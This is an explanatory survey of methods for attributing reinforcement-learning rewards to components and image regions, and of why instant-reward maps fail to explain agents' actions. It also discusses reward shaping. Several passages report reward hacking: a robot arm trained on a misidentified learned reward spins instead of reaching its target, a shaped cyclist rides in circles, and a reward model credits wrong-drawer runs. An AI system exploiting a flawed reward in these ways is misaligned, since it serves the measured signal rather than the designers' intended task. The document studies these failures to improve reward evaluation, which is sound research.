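Suppose two corridors each contain a blue coin with a red coin behind it. Each coin gives a reward of 1, and the agent has time for only one corridor. To reach a red coin, it has to pick up the blue one first. Under Grimm and Singh's objective, without discounting, a split by colour scores at most 1 and a split by corridor scores 4. If both red coins were in one corridor and both blue coins in the other, the same objective would split the reward by colour. The instant reward for each coin is 1 in both layouts, so the splits differ because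 the routes do. This dependence on routes may also be why the Atari components followed the player's position.

*RD2*, which the same researchers wrote a year after their first paper, proposes a criterion that doesn't use policies or returns. Each component should depend on as few features of the state as possible, and on different features from the other components. Formally, sᵢ is the smallest set of features that predicts component i as well as the full state does, and H(sᵢ) is the amount of information in it. The best split minimises Σᵢ H(sᵢ), provided the components add up to the reward and no set sᵢ is contained in another.

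Applied to Monster-Treasure, the criterion rules out all the useless splits that Lin, Yang and colleagues consider:

| Split | Features the first component needs | Features the second component needs | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half each | agent, monster, treasure | agent, monster, treasure | No, the sets are the same |
| Everything and nothing | agent, monster, treasure | none | No, the first set contains the second |
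| Monster plus half the treasure, and the other half | agent, monster, treasure | agent, treasure | No, the first set contains the second |
| Monster and treasure | agent, monster | agent, treasure | Yes |

However, it does not rule out the split from the start of this section that moves 3 from the treasure component to the monster component. Adding or subtracting a constant requires no new features, so the two sets of features stay the same. The amount moved could also vary with the agent's position, because both components already depend on that position. Lin, Yang and colleagues note that several splits can be equally good, but their example only swaps two components, which is harmless.

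To apply the criterion to images, they use a network that turns the frame into a grid of features. Each component has a mask mᵢ, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that determines how much of each feature l it can use, and a small network predicts the component from the masked features and the action. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

L_sum = (r − Σᵢ rᵢ)²

L_mini = Σᵢ log Σₗ mᵢₗ

L_div = −Σᵢ≠ⱼ log Σₗ max(0, mᵢₗ − mⱼₗ)

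The first term makes the components add up to the reward. The second, L_mini, makes the masks small. The third, L_div, rewards each component for using features that the other does not. With the three features of Monster-Treasure, the masks (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) give L_mini = 2 log 2, or about 1.39, and L_div = 0. If both masks were (1, 1, 1), L_mini would rise to about 2.20, and L_div would be infinite because neither component would have a feature of its own. A second version of L_div penalises a component if the features of another component can predict it.

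In the Monster-Treasure experiment, the network received the coordinates of the agent, monster and treasure, and only the total reward as a training signal. The masks converged to the intended features. The paper gives these examples of the predicted components:

| Event | True treasure and monster components | Predicted components | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure | 2 and 0 | 1.85 and 0.13 | 1.99 |
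| Monster | 0 and −2 | −0.14 and −1.86 | −2.00 |
| Neither | 0 and 0 | 0.11 and −0.15 | −0.04 |
| Both at once | 2 and −2 | 1.92 and −1.84 | 0.08 |

The last two rows give the best reason to split rewards. The total is 0 in both, but the components distinguish a step in which nothing happened from one in which a gain and a loss cancelled out. Grimm and Singh's softmax could not have made this distinction. In every row, the errors in the two components have opposite signs and largely cancel in the total, as one would expect if small amounts can move between components with little penalty. A top-k rule would be unwise here because, in the third row, it would present the treasure, with its 0.11, as the reason for an action that earned nothing.

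The Atari results are similar but less clean. In UpNDown, the first component received 1.68 and 1.98 of the reward of 2 for jumping on a car, and the second received 2.85 and 2.78 of the reward of 3 for reaching a flag. (Zhang and colleagues list 400 points for a car and 100 for a flag, so the two papers differ on which event has the larger reward.) In Gopher, the first component received most of the 0.15 for filling a hole. But when the agent caught a gopher for 0.8, the first component still received 0.21 or 0.24, more than a quarter of the reward, although it is supposed to correspond to the ground.

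Lin, Yang and colleagues also trained an action value for each component, using the learned split as the reward. These agents learned faster than Rainbow and the earlier distributional method, after a slow start that the researchers attributed to noisy components. Faster learning is indirect evidence that the split works as an explanation, since a split can help training without matching a person's idea of what earned the reward.

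RD2 is more practical for explanation than the earlier distributional method because it can split the reward for any state and action, including those of another agent. The earlier method yields sub-rewards only for steps that its own agent has played. RD2's saliency maps also show how each pixel affects a component of the instant reward rather than an action value. RD2 therefore fits the StateMask description better than any of the four papers that Cheng and colleagues cite for it.

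In UpNDown, the maps marked the flag when the agent reached it and the other cars when the agent jumped on them. In Gopher, the first component's map marked the ground and the second's marked the gopher. But the second map marked the gopher all the time, even when the agent was filling a hole and the second component received only 0.02 or 0.03 of the 0.15 reward.

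## How is reward traced to a region of the observation?

In some environments, the rules already state which part of the picture earned what. Suppose a game pays 3 for each coin in view and deducts 2 for each bomb. The reward is then a sum over the visible objects:

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xⱼ is 1 if object j is in the picture and 0 if it is not, and wⱼ is the reward it contributes. The reward for a picture with two coins and a bomb is 3 + 3 − 2 = 4. Removing object j changes the reward by exactly wⱼ, whatever else is in the picture, so its share is unambiguous.

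Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, designed robot tasks with rewards close to this form. The reward is a sum of indicators, each equal to 1 if a property holds and 0 otherwise. For a flying robot looking for a place to land, the properties include whether the surface is flat and whether it is away from crowds. Each action is a movement carried out at the position of one pixel, so the reward belongs to whatever is at that pixel. But the terms of the sum are properties rather than regions, so a purple cube can earn separate rewards for its colour and its shape that both belong to the same patch of the image.

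In most environments, either reward isn't assigned to individual objects or the user can't read the code that assigns it. Researchers usually train a reward model instead, which is a network that predicts the reward from the observation. Michaud and colleagues recorded an expert policy playing and trained their networks to match the reward at each recorded step. For Atari games, the input was the four latest frames, each 84 by 84 pixels. A researcher can then trace the network's output back to its input. The resulting map explains the network's prediction, but it explains the environment's reward only if the prediction and the reward depend on the same things.

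### Four ways to trace a prediction

The cheapest method is the gradient. The program feeds the observation o to the reward model R̂ and calculates, for each pixel i, how fast the predicted reward changes as the pixel gets brighter:

gᵢ = ∂R̂(o) / ∂oᵢ

One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel, but the gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes. If the predicted reward has levelled off at 10, making a coin slightly darker may change nothing, even though removing the coin would lower the prediction by all 10 points. The gradient is also a rate (reward per unit of brightness), so its values don't add up to the reward and can't be compared with a threshold in points.

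Occlusion makes a larger change. It blurs region i, as Greydanus and colleagues did, or covers it completely, and records the drop in the predicted reward:

cᵢ = R̂(o) − R̂(o without region i)

This number is in units of reward, and its sign distinguishes a gain from a penalty. Whoever applies the method has to choose what counts as a region and what to fill the covered area with, since the network may respond to a black square as if it were an object. Saulières distinguishes saliency maps of pixels from maps of whole objects, and the two can look different for the same action.

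Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, treat the regions as players who earn the reward together. Let v(S) be the predicted reward when only the regions in the set S are visible. The program starts with an empty picture, adds the n regions one at a time and records how much the reward changes when region i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders:

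φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of regions in S. *SCAR* (2025) uses the same calculation to divide a reward model's score for a piece of text among its words or sentences. It lists four properties that together uniquely determine this division: the values add up to the whole score, parts that contribute equally get equal values, a part that never changes the score gets 0, and when two scores are added, each part's value is the sum of its values for the two scores.

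Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of subsets doubles with each added input. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) gives the example "I like apples", whose three words form 2³ = 8 subsets. For longer texts, the paper uses the Owen value, a related measure that takes less computation. Twenty patches of a game frame form about a million subsets, and the 121 pixels of the grid game form more than 10³⁶. Most of these subsets are also pictures that were not in the model's training data, so its predictions for them may be poor. Michaud and colleagues tried Shapley values and several refined gradient methods on their reward models and report, without details, that all performed poorly.

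The fourth method learns a mask like those in RD2, with a number mᵢ between 0 and 1 for each region, and predicts the reward from the masked observation m · o. In its simplest form, training minimises

(r − R̂(m · o))² + λ Σᵢ mᵢ

The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises every region that the mask lets through, and λ sets the balance between them. A mask value of 1 means only that the region is available to the model, not that the region earned any points.

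### Two regions and ten points

When the reward is a sum over objects, occlusion and Shapley values both give wⱼ. They differ when the effect of one region depends on another. Suppose a picture has two regions, A and B, and the reward model is perfect. In one game, the agent earns 10 only if both regions are present, like a key and a door. In another, it earns 10 if either is present.

| Visible regions | Reward if both are needed | Reward if either is enough |
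|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 10 |
| B only | 0 | 10 |
| A and B | 10 | 10 |

Suppose both regions are present and the reward is 10. If the reward requires both regions, covering either one lowers it to 0, so occlusion assigns 10 to each, for a total of 20. If either region is enough, covering one leaves the reward at 10, so occlusion assigns 0 to each.

A region's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders in which the regions can be added. If both regions are needed, the second one added contributes the whole 10. If either is enough, the first one added does. Each region therefore contributes 10 in one order and 0 in the other, so its Shapley value is 5 in both games.

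| Method | Both needed: A and B | Selected at a threshold of 6 | Either enough: A and B | Selected at a threshold of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 10 and 10 | A and B | 0 and 0 | Neither |
| Shapley | 5 and 5 | Neither | 5 and 5 | Neither |

With the same picture, model and threshold, one user learns that A and B are the reason for the action and another learns that there is no reason. Lowering the threshold to 4 makes the Shapley rule select both regions in both games, but then the user can't tell the games apart, and a top-1 rule has to break a tie every time.

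Whether a patch passes the threshold also depends on patch size. If an object earns 10 points and the model needs all four patches that cover it, each patch has a Shapley value of 2.5 and none passes. Occlusion gives each patch a value of 10.

A learned mask has to let both regions through if both are needed. If either is enough, the penalty on size makes the mask drop one, and since A and B are equally good, which one it drops depends on chance during training. The user would see only one region marked and might conclude that the other was irrelevant.

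The table leaves out the gradient because it depends on what the network predicts for partly faded regions, which the four rewards don't determine. If the prediction in the first game is 10 times the visibility of A times the visibility of B, the gradient with respect to each region's visibility is 10 at full visibility, the same as with occlusion. If the prediction instead jumps from 0 to 10 once both regions are half visible, that gradient is 0.

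All of these numbers are valid. Occlusion measures what would happen if one region alone disappeared, while Shapley values divide a total among the regions. The recipe requires contributions that add up to the reward, which favours Shapley values, but occlusion is more useful to a user who wants to know whether the key mattered.

### Causal State Distillation

*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is probably the closest published match to literally assigning instant reward to regions of the observation. Its method splits the instant reward into components and learns a mask over the picture for each one. Lu, Zhao and colleagues started from the kind of agent that Juozapaitis and colleagues had built, which has a separate action value for each type of reward. They objected that its explanations don't show which parts of the state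 those values depend on.

Lu and colleagues first added a prediction task. In Gopher, the network also had to predict both components of the instant reward (0.15 for a filled hole, 0.8 for the gopher) from the current state and action, with the true components as training targets. The added task lowered the agent's score by about 8 per cent, which they consider moderate, and let them draw saliency maps of the predicted reward next to maps of the action values. When they supplied only the total reward, the maps got worse. Some marked a passing bird, and others marked nothing in particular.

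They therefore added masks. The version called R-Mask is built much like RD2, with an encoder ψ for the frame s, and a mask mᵢ and a small reward network R̂ᵢ for each component. Only the total reward r is known. Training combines four objectives:

1. The encoder should ignore whatever the designer knows to be irrelevant, which in Atari games is the score display. The program mixes part of the frame's frequency content (the amplitudes, which carry low-level statistics) with that of a frame without a score. It then trains the encoder to produce similar features for the original and the altered frame by maximising cos(ψ(s), ψ(s′)).
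2. The predicted components should add up to the reward, so training minimises the size of Σᵢ R̂ᵢ(mᵢ · ψ(s), a) − r.
3. Each mask should let through as little as possible. In practice, training penalises both the size of the mask and its logarithm. The second penalty is the same as the L_mini term in RD2.
4. Different masks should let through different information, so training minimises the estimated mutual information between each pair of masked states.

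A second version, Q-Mask, uses the masked features to estimate action values instead of rewards. It drops the second objective and requires the true reward components. The target for component i is the usual Q-learning target, rᵢ + γQᵢ(next masked state, a*), where a* is the best action overall. A Q-Mask mask therefore marks what the agent needs to predict its future reward of one type, whereas an R-Mask mask marks what it needs to predict the current step's reward.

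In Gopher, R-Mask handled a case where the hand-written rule in the previous section failed. The agent filled a hole and hit the gopher in the same step, earning 0.95. One mask marked the gopher and the agent, and its network predicted 0.827, close to the true 0.8. The other mask marked the ground, and its network predicted 0.199 instead of 0.15. Both predictions are shares of an instant reward, each tied to a visible part of the frame. To explain why the agent had moved left one step earlier, when the reward was 0, Lu and colleagues used the component action values.

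The table compares R-Mask with R-Mask Lite, which omits objectives 3 and 4. It shows how often the agent picks the same action from the masked input as from the full one, roughly what share of the input the masks keep, and the game score.

| Game | Version | Same action | Share kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | R-Mask | 84.6% | 0.106 | 14.5 |
| Gopher | R-Mask Lite | 79.9% | 0.488 | 12.5 |
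| MsPacman | R-Mask | 65.8% | 0.435 | 27.9 |
| MsPacman | R-Mask Lite | 88.2% | 0.932 | 29.7 |

The Gopher result is impressive because masks that keep about a tenth of the input preserve most of the agent's choices. The 88.2 per cent in MsPacman is less impressive because those masks keep almost the whole picture, and a mask that kept all of it would reach 100 per cent without explaining anything. Lu and colleagues also measured how much the masks overlap, but these scores are hard to interpret because they describe higher values as better in one passage and lower values as better in another.

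MsPacman is harder because its rewards depend on one another. The agent earns 0.25 for a dot, 1 for an energy pill and 5 for each ghost, but it can eat ghosts only after eating a pill, which turns them blue. The ghost mask and the pill mask often came out similar. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the link between the two rewards, which they say "violates our assumption of additivity". However, the reward at each step is still the sum of the rewards for dots, pills and ghosts. The link instead breaks the fourth objective's assumption that each component has its own causes. The method also predicted the dots' reward poorly, possibly because 0.25 is small next to 5, and it rarely produced a compact mask for them because they lie all over the maze.

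The small game Monster-Treasure exposes another weakness. The agent stands between the treasure on its right and the monster on its left, and R-Mask predicts both components for each move:

| Move | True treasure and monster components | Predicted components | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 and 0 | 2.288 and −0.290 | 1.998 |
| Left | 0 and −2 | 0.287 and −2.189 | −1.902 |
| Up | 0 and 0 | 0.312 and −0.295 | 0.017 |
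| Down | 0 and 0 | 0.280 and −0.262 | 0.018 |

The totals are good, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that the agent's decisions are trustworthy. But the treasure component is about 0.3 too high in every row, and the monster component is too low by a similar amount. This is the constant shift described in the previous section, which neither the sum nor the masks can rule out.

### Reward maps against action-value maps

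Lu and colleagues argue that reward saliency is more informative about an agent's momentary behaviour than action-value saliency, because a predicted reward concerns only the next step. An action value combines all the reward the agent expects later into one number, which they think can distort the order of cause and effect.

The paper's main evidence is one Gopher frame in which the agent has filled a hole and earned a reward of 0.15. The paper applies Grad-CAM, a gradient method that produces coarse heat maps from a network's internal image features, to this frame. The map for the ground component's action value highlights the score display, which changes because of the reward and so cannot be its cause. The map for the predicted reward highlights the agent's body and the far left of the ground. The paper describes these areas as relevant but not precise.

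A single frame is weak evidence for a general claim, and Michaud and colleagues' Seaquest result is evidence against it, since the reward map there marked the score display. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the models received different inputs. Michaud and colleagues' Atari models predicted the reward from the frames after the move, when the Seaquest score had already changed, whereas Lu and colleagues' network predicted it from the state before the move, when the new score was not yet visible. A reward map is therefore as likely as a value map to mark the scoreboard if the model's input already shows the new score.

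The evidence from the masks is also mixed. In the Atari games, Lu and colleagues found R-Mask's masks more distinct than Q-Mask's and freer of irrelevant objects. In Monster-Treasure, where the correct masks are known, Q-Mask did better, with an average error score of 0.51 compared with 1.91 for R-Mask. Lu and colleagues regard scores below 1 as good. But Q-Mask learned from the true reward components and R-Mask only from their sum, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting rewards instead of values.

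Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their conclusions rest on their own reading of the masks, and they leave a user study to future work. Their claim holds in a narrow sense, because a map of the instant reward excludes later rewards by construction and so can isolate what brings reward now. But one frame of Gopher is not enough to establish whether the agent acted on that immediate reward.

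### Maps of learned reward models

Reward maps have proved more useful for checking rewards than for explaining actions. Many systems have no hand-written reward function, so they train on a learned one, and developers want to know what it depends on.

In the grid game, the gradients were far larger for the picture after the move than for the one before it. Michaud and colleagues therefore suspected that the model was following the rule described earlier, predicting 1 when no goal block is visible, and they confirmed this by editing the pictures. When they added a second goal block, the model predicted about 0 for an agent that had just reached the original one, and with many blocks it predicted a negative reward. Yet agents trained on this faulty reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even in a version with two goals.

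Similarly, the Seaquest model's predictions became very noisy when the score display was removed, as expected from the reward map, but agents trained on those predictions still earned 540 points, compared with 712 with the display. Removing the display also lowered the score of agents trained on the true reward, from 1,746 to 934. A region can therefore dominate the reward map but matter much less for the behaviour that the reward produces.

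Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found a case where a weak entry in the gradient map mattered a great deal. They trained reward models on comparisons between runs of a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. The inputs were named quantities such as joint speeds, so each entry in the map had a clear meaning. The model ranked about 97 per cent of unseen pairs correctly, but an arm trained on it folded up and spun. That arm succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts, compared with 83 per cent for one trained on the true reward.

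The gradient for joint speed was only slightly positive, but speed can vary very widely, and a small gradient multiplied by a large change yields a large reward. Tien and colleagues spotted the problem by comparing the gradient map with a map of how much each quantity had changed during the run. A rule that kept only the largest gradients could easily have dropped the one input that explained the spinning.

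Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, address the problem raised by Φ in the grid game, where two rewards that lead to the same best policy produce different maps. They transform the learned reward into a simpler equivalent before visualising it, and report that the result is often much easier to understand. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, presents this as a way to evaluate reward models. The method suits that purpose well, but it has a drawback for explaining a single step, because the map no longer shows the reward the agent received at that step.

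More recent work changes the scene itself instead of blurring a patch. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined Robometer, a model that scores a robot's performance from camera images and a written instruction. When the instruction was to open the middle drawer, runs that opened the upper drawer scored 0.61 on average, almost as high as the 0.64 for successful runs. The average over all runs was 0.32.

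Luo and colleagues then put every object that the instruction did not name back in its starting position in the simulator, rendered the images again and had Robometer score them. The average score for wrong-drawer runs fell by about 0.42 to 0.19, while the average for successful runs fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Moving the wrong object had therefore contributed about 0.42 to the score of the failed runs. In a task of stacking coloured cubes, the score for stacking the wrong cube fell from 0.67 to 0.01. This method is occlusion applied to whole objects, and it avoids unnatural images because the altered scene could really occur.

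The attribution was also accurate enough to improve training. When Luo and colleagues trained robots on the original score, the share of wrong-drawer runs rose from 14 to 25 per cent. With the re-rendered score, it rose only to 16 per cent, about as much as with the simulator's true signal for task completion. Rendering the images a second time without resetting the objects did not help, so the improvement came from removing the wrong object's contribution. The method needs a simulator that can restore objects to their earlier positions and an instruction that determines which objects should count.

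Moving an object also helps show whether reward depends on the object or its location. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), models had to learn a reward feature for closeness to a laptop. When people corrected only the robot's movements, every model tied the feature to the area where the laptop and a cup had started. After people moved the laptop, one model learned a feature close to the correct one. A bright patch on a reward map is ambiguous in the same way, since it could represent the laptop or the area around it.

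For language models, *reward-lens* traces scores to layers of the network instead of parts of the input. In two reward models, the last layer of a certain type was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs of answers in every category tested, whether helpfulness or safety. A layer that ranks near the top for almost every input can't explain why a particular answer scored well.

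### Rewards with no place in the picture

All of these methods look for the source of the reward in the observation, but some rewards don't come from anything there, such as a penalty for each step that passes. Robometer's published training recipe, for instance, combines a penalty per step with a reward for progress. Suppose the game in which both A and B are needed also subtracts 1 point per step, so the reward is 9 when both are present and −1 otherwise. Occlusion still gives 10 to each region. The Shapley values are still 5 and 5, because they add up to the difference between the rewards for the full and the empty picture, which is still 10.

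The remaining −1 belongs to no region. A method could list it separately as a constant, but the recipe has no entry for one and requires the regions' contributions to add up to 9. It could subtract half a point from each region, and the explanation would then credit A and B with 4.5 each. R-Mask also has no separate entry for a constant. Its reward networks can add one to any component without using any pixels, so the time penalty may be counted as part of the gopher's reward or the ground's. The true reward for Tien and colleagues' robot arm included a related penalty for the effort of the movement, which depends on the action and not on where anything is.

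Hidden counters are harder to notice. If a game gives 10 points for every fifth coin but shows no count, a model that receives only the current frame cannot identify the fifth coin. Training on squared error therefore pushes its prediction towards the average, 2 points per coin. The resulting map looks reasonable, but it assigns 2 points to every coin when four out of five are worth nothing and the fifth is worth 10.

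Tien and colleagues tested what a reward model learns when its input omits the real cause of the reward. In a simulated task where a robot feeds a person with a spoon, they withheld information about the food from the model. The model gave more weight to the distance between spoon and mouth, and also to a joint angle and two parts of the action that had no bearing on the true reward. Robots trained on this model moved the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. They succeeded in 4 per cent of attempts, compared with 97 per cent when the model received the missing information. Robots trained on the true reward succeeded in 99 per cent of attempts without observing the food, so the hidden information was essential for predicting the reward but not for acting well. A saliency map of the faulty model would have highlighted the wrong inputs without showing that anything was missing.

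Sometimes the cause of a reward was visible only in earlier frames. Suppose the submarine in Seaquest fires a torpedo that hits a shark 20 steps later, when the submarine is already rising for oxygen. A good reward map at the moment of the hit correctly marks the torpedo and the shark as the source of the points. But the agent earned those points by firing, not by its current action of rising, and the map can't mark the moment of firing because the input covers only four frames. The energy pill in MsPacman poses the same problem. By the time the agent eats a ghost, the pill that made this possible has gone from the maze, and its only trace in the picture is the ghost's blue colour.

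## When does the instant reward miss the reason for an action?

Agents often act for points they will only receive later, as with the torpedo in Seaquest and the energy pill in MsPacman. A map of instant reward leaves out these later points, as a small example shows.

### The coin and the key

An agent stands in a corridor. If it moves left, it picks up a coin, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. If it moves right, it picks up a key, which gives no reward but opens a door, and five steps later the agent receives a reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving left has an action value of 1 and moving right has an action value of 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.90, so the agent moves right.

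The recipe cannot explain this move because the instant reward is 0, as at the first step of the grid game, which leaves nothing to divide among the regions. The user could ask for the map of the move to the left instead, but that map would mark the coin, which the agent passed up. Neither map would mark the key, which is the reason for the move.

The choice also depends on the discount factor γ. The two moves are equally good when 10γ⁵ = 1, or γ is about 0.63. Below that value, the agent takes the coin.

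| | Left, to the coin | Right, to the key | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant reward | 1 | 0 | |
| Action value with γ = 0.9 | 1 | 5.90 | Right |
| Action value with γ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.31 | Left |

### Two agents, one reward function

The two agents in the table face the same corridor and the same rewards, yet they go opposite ways. This gives a general argument against explaining actions by instant reward:

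1. The environment's rules alone determine the instant reward for each action in each state.
2. A reward map depends only on this reward, the observation, the action and the method that draws the map.
3. For a given observation and action, every agent therefore has the same reward map.
4. In the corridor, the agent with a γ of 0.9 goes right and the agent with a γ of 0.5 goes left.
5. Something that is the same for both agents cannot explain why they act differently.

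Reward maps therefore cannot explain why one agent takes the coin and the other takes the key. The explanation has to mention something about the agent, such as its discount factor, action values or policy.

The reward belongs to the environment almost by definition. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places the reward computation outside the agent even when it happens inside a robot's body. The reward defines the agent's task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will.

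The two users would see different pictures because each explanation covers the move that the agent made. One would get a blank map and the other a map with the coin marked. But the pictures differ only because the moves differ, and the difference between the moves is what we wanted to explain.

A developer can't tell from the map whether the agent is short-sighted, has never reached the door and so doesn't know what the key is for, or turns left in every corridor, with or without a coin. The developer would raise the discount factor of the first agent, give the second more chances to explore and retrain the third on more varied corridors. A better objection is that an explanation of one agent doesn't have to distinguish it from other agents. "It went left because the coin gives a reward of 1" is a perfectly good account of the short-sighted agent, but the developer can't choose the right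 change without knowing which agent it is.

### The agent's own reward model

The argument assumes that the map shows the environment's reward. The agent that Lu and colleagues trained on Gopher predicts the reward inside its own network, so a map of that prediction depends on the agent. This is a fair reply, but the argument still applies when developers train a reward model on human preferences and use it to train several policies, because those policies all share one reward function.

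Suppose each agent in the corridor has its own accurate reward model. Both models predict 1 for the move to the left and 0 for the move to the right. Their maps may differ in detail, because one model may detect the coin by its colour and the other by its position in the corridor. But neither prediction depends on the discount factor, so the maps still don't explain why the agents choose different moves.

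The reply is more useful when the agent predicts the reward wrongly. For example, an agent might predict that touching the key immediately gives a reward of 10. The map for its move to the right would then mark the key, revealing a mistake that no map of the true reward could show. This mistake explains the move only if the agent uses the prediction to choose, as it would if it planned ahead by adding up predicted rewards. The Gopher agent chooses its moves by their action values, so deleting the reward predictions after training would not change its moves.

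Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the information needed to predict the reward and the information needed to decide well are "highly correlated but not necessarily equivalent". In the corridor, the two have little in common. The coin is enough to predict the reward of either move, so a method that keeps its masks as small as possible would hide the key, which the agent needs to see to choose well.

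For the same reason, Lu and colleagues needed action values to explain a move to the left in Gopher that earned no reward but put the agent in position to collect two rewards together.

### Steps without reward

In many tasks, nearly every step has zero instant reward, like the move towards the key. The Atari version of Pong gives a reward only when someone wins a point, and Guo and colleagues class it with the games in which only the last step has a non-zero reward. The recipe therefore has no reward to assign to regions for almost all of a rally.

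Cheng and colleagues use Pong to show that some steps with no instant reward decide the game. While the ball is flying towards the opponent, the agent can move at random for a few steps without much effect on the result. When the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle, a random move will probably lose the point. The instant reward is 0 in both situations, so it doesn't distinguish the steps that matter from the ones that don't.

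Designers often make rewards sparse on purpose. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* recommends rewarding a chess program only for winning, not for capturing pieces or controlling the centre of the board, because a program rewarded for captures might learn to take pieces and lose the game. The reward should specify what the designer wants and leave the agent to find out how to get it. A reward designed this way leaves out the things a person would give as reasons for a move, such as an exposed queen.

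More frequent rewards do not necessarily help explain an action. In the standard version of Cart Pole, where a cart balances a pole, the agent earns 1 for every step that the pole stays up. An episode can last 500 steps (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2023, *ASAP*), and at nearly all of them pushing left and pushing right both earn 1. A robot that has to escape from a maze often loses 1 per step, whichever way it turns. When every action earns the same reward, the reward explains the agent's choice no better than a reward of 0 would.

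The reward for an action can arrive a whole season later. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) studies a policy that sets the daily amount of irrigation water, based on humidity, crop weight and radiation, to produce a large yield at harvest. If the whole reward arrives on the last day, a reward map of that day shows a ripe field, but it can't show the dry week in spring that made watering worthwhile. The maps for that week are blank because no reward arrived then.

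### Losses accepted and dangers avoided

A blank map at least shows the user that something is missing. But when an agent accepts a worse reward now for a better one later, the map can mislead the user about why the agent acted.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a battery-powered robot that collects empty cans. When the battery is low, the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go and recharge. Recharging earns no reward, and a search that drains the battery completely earns −3 because someone has to rescue the robot and recharge it.

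The chapter leaves the other numbers open, so suppose that a search brings in 3 cans and waiting brings in 1. With a full battery, a search leaves the battery low half the time. With a low battery, a search succeeds six times out of ten and otherwise ends in a rescue. If γ is 0.9 and the robot acts as well as possible afterwards, its options with a low battery are:

| Action | Expected instant reward | Action value |
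|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 17.76 |
| Search | 0.6 | 18.10 |
| Recharge | 0 | 18.62 |

The actions rank in opposite orders in the two columns. A user who judged the robot by its instant reward would conclude that it had picked the worst action.

The corridor can produce a similar confusion. Suppose that picking up the key gives a reward of −2. Going right is still better, with an action value of −2 + 5.90 = 3.90, but the map of that move now marks the key as a loss of 2. If the method ranks regions by absolute size and doesn't display the sign, the user sees the right object highlighted, but only because of its penalty. If the method displays the sign, the agent seems to have accepted a penalty for no reason.

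Avoiding danger leaves even less to mark, because nothing happens when the agent succeeds. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) presents a saliency method called VisionMask and includes two examples from a Mario game. In one, Mario jumps to the right, and the paper explains that he wants to land on two enemies to clear his path and earn a reward. In the other, he moves left to stay away from two biting plants on pipes. VisionMask marks the enemies in the first frame and the plants in the second, but it explains the choice of action, not the reward. A reward map could mark the enemies when Mario lands on them, but it has nothing to mark when he keeps away from the plants.

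One could also draw the map for an action that the agent rejected. If staying put lost points on the very next step, that map would mark the plants. This works only if the danger is one step away and the game deducts points for it. In the version of MsPacman that Lu and colleagues used, all rewards are zero or positive. Running into a ghost earns 0, and so does running away through an empty corridor. Pacman runs because losing its last life would end its chance to eat more dots, pills and ghosts, and this loss appears only in the action values.

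### Moving the future into the instant reward

An obvious fix is to reward the agent for picking up the key, but extra rewards can easily change what the agent learns to do. Klassen (2016), in a lecture titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that has to reach a goal. Each step has a reward of −1, and the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the bicycle gets more reward by going round in a circle than by finishing. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment in which this happened. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

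Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace such failures to extra rewards that don't come from a potential. A potential is a number Φ(s) for each state, as in the grid game, and the shaped reward for a step from state s to state s′ is

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step forward still gives a reward of 2, but a step back now gives −4. Going forward and back gives −2 in total, as it did before the change.

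The same cancellation happens over a whole run. The agent gains each state's potential on arriving and loses it on leaving, and the discount factors match, so only the potential of the starting state remains. The return therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. The policy has no influence on where the run starts, as Jenner and Gleave note, so policies keep their order. Klassen derives the equivalent result for action values:

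Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action does not change. The equation holds for any policy.

When episodes end, this works only if the final states have a potential of 0. If the state after taking the coin had a potential of 10 and all the other potentials were 0, the reward for taking the coin would be 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and the agent would take it.

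*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also contains a partial converse. If nothing more is known about the environment, the only changes certain to preserve the best policy are rescaling the reward and adding a potential in this way. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, the original proof made a strong assumption about the environment's transitions, and later work by Jenner and others needed a weaker one.

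A potential, which filled a blank reward map in the grid game, can also reverse what a map shows. Suppose Φ is 5 for the state just after picking up the key and 0 for all others. The move to the right then gives a reward of 4.5, and the next step gives −5. If Φ is −5 for that state instead, the two rewards are −4.5 and 5. The best policy is the same in all three versions of the corridor, but the map shows the key as worth nothing, as a gain or as a loss. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues which things computed from a reward function, like the best policy, stay the same under such changes.

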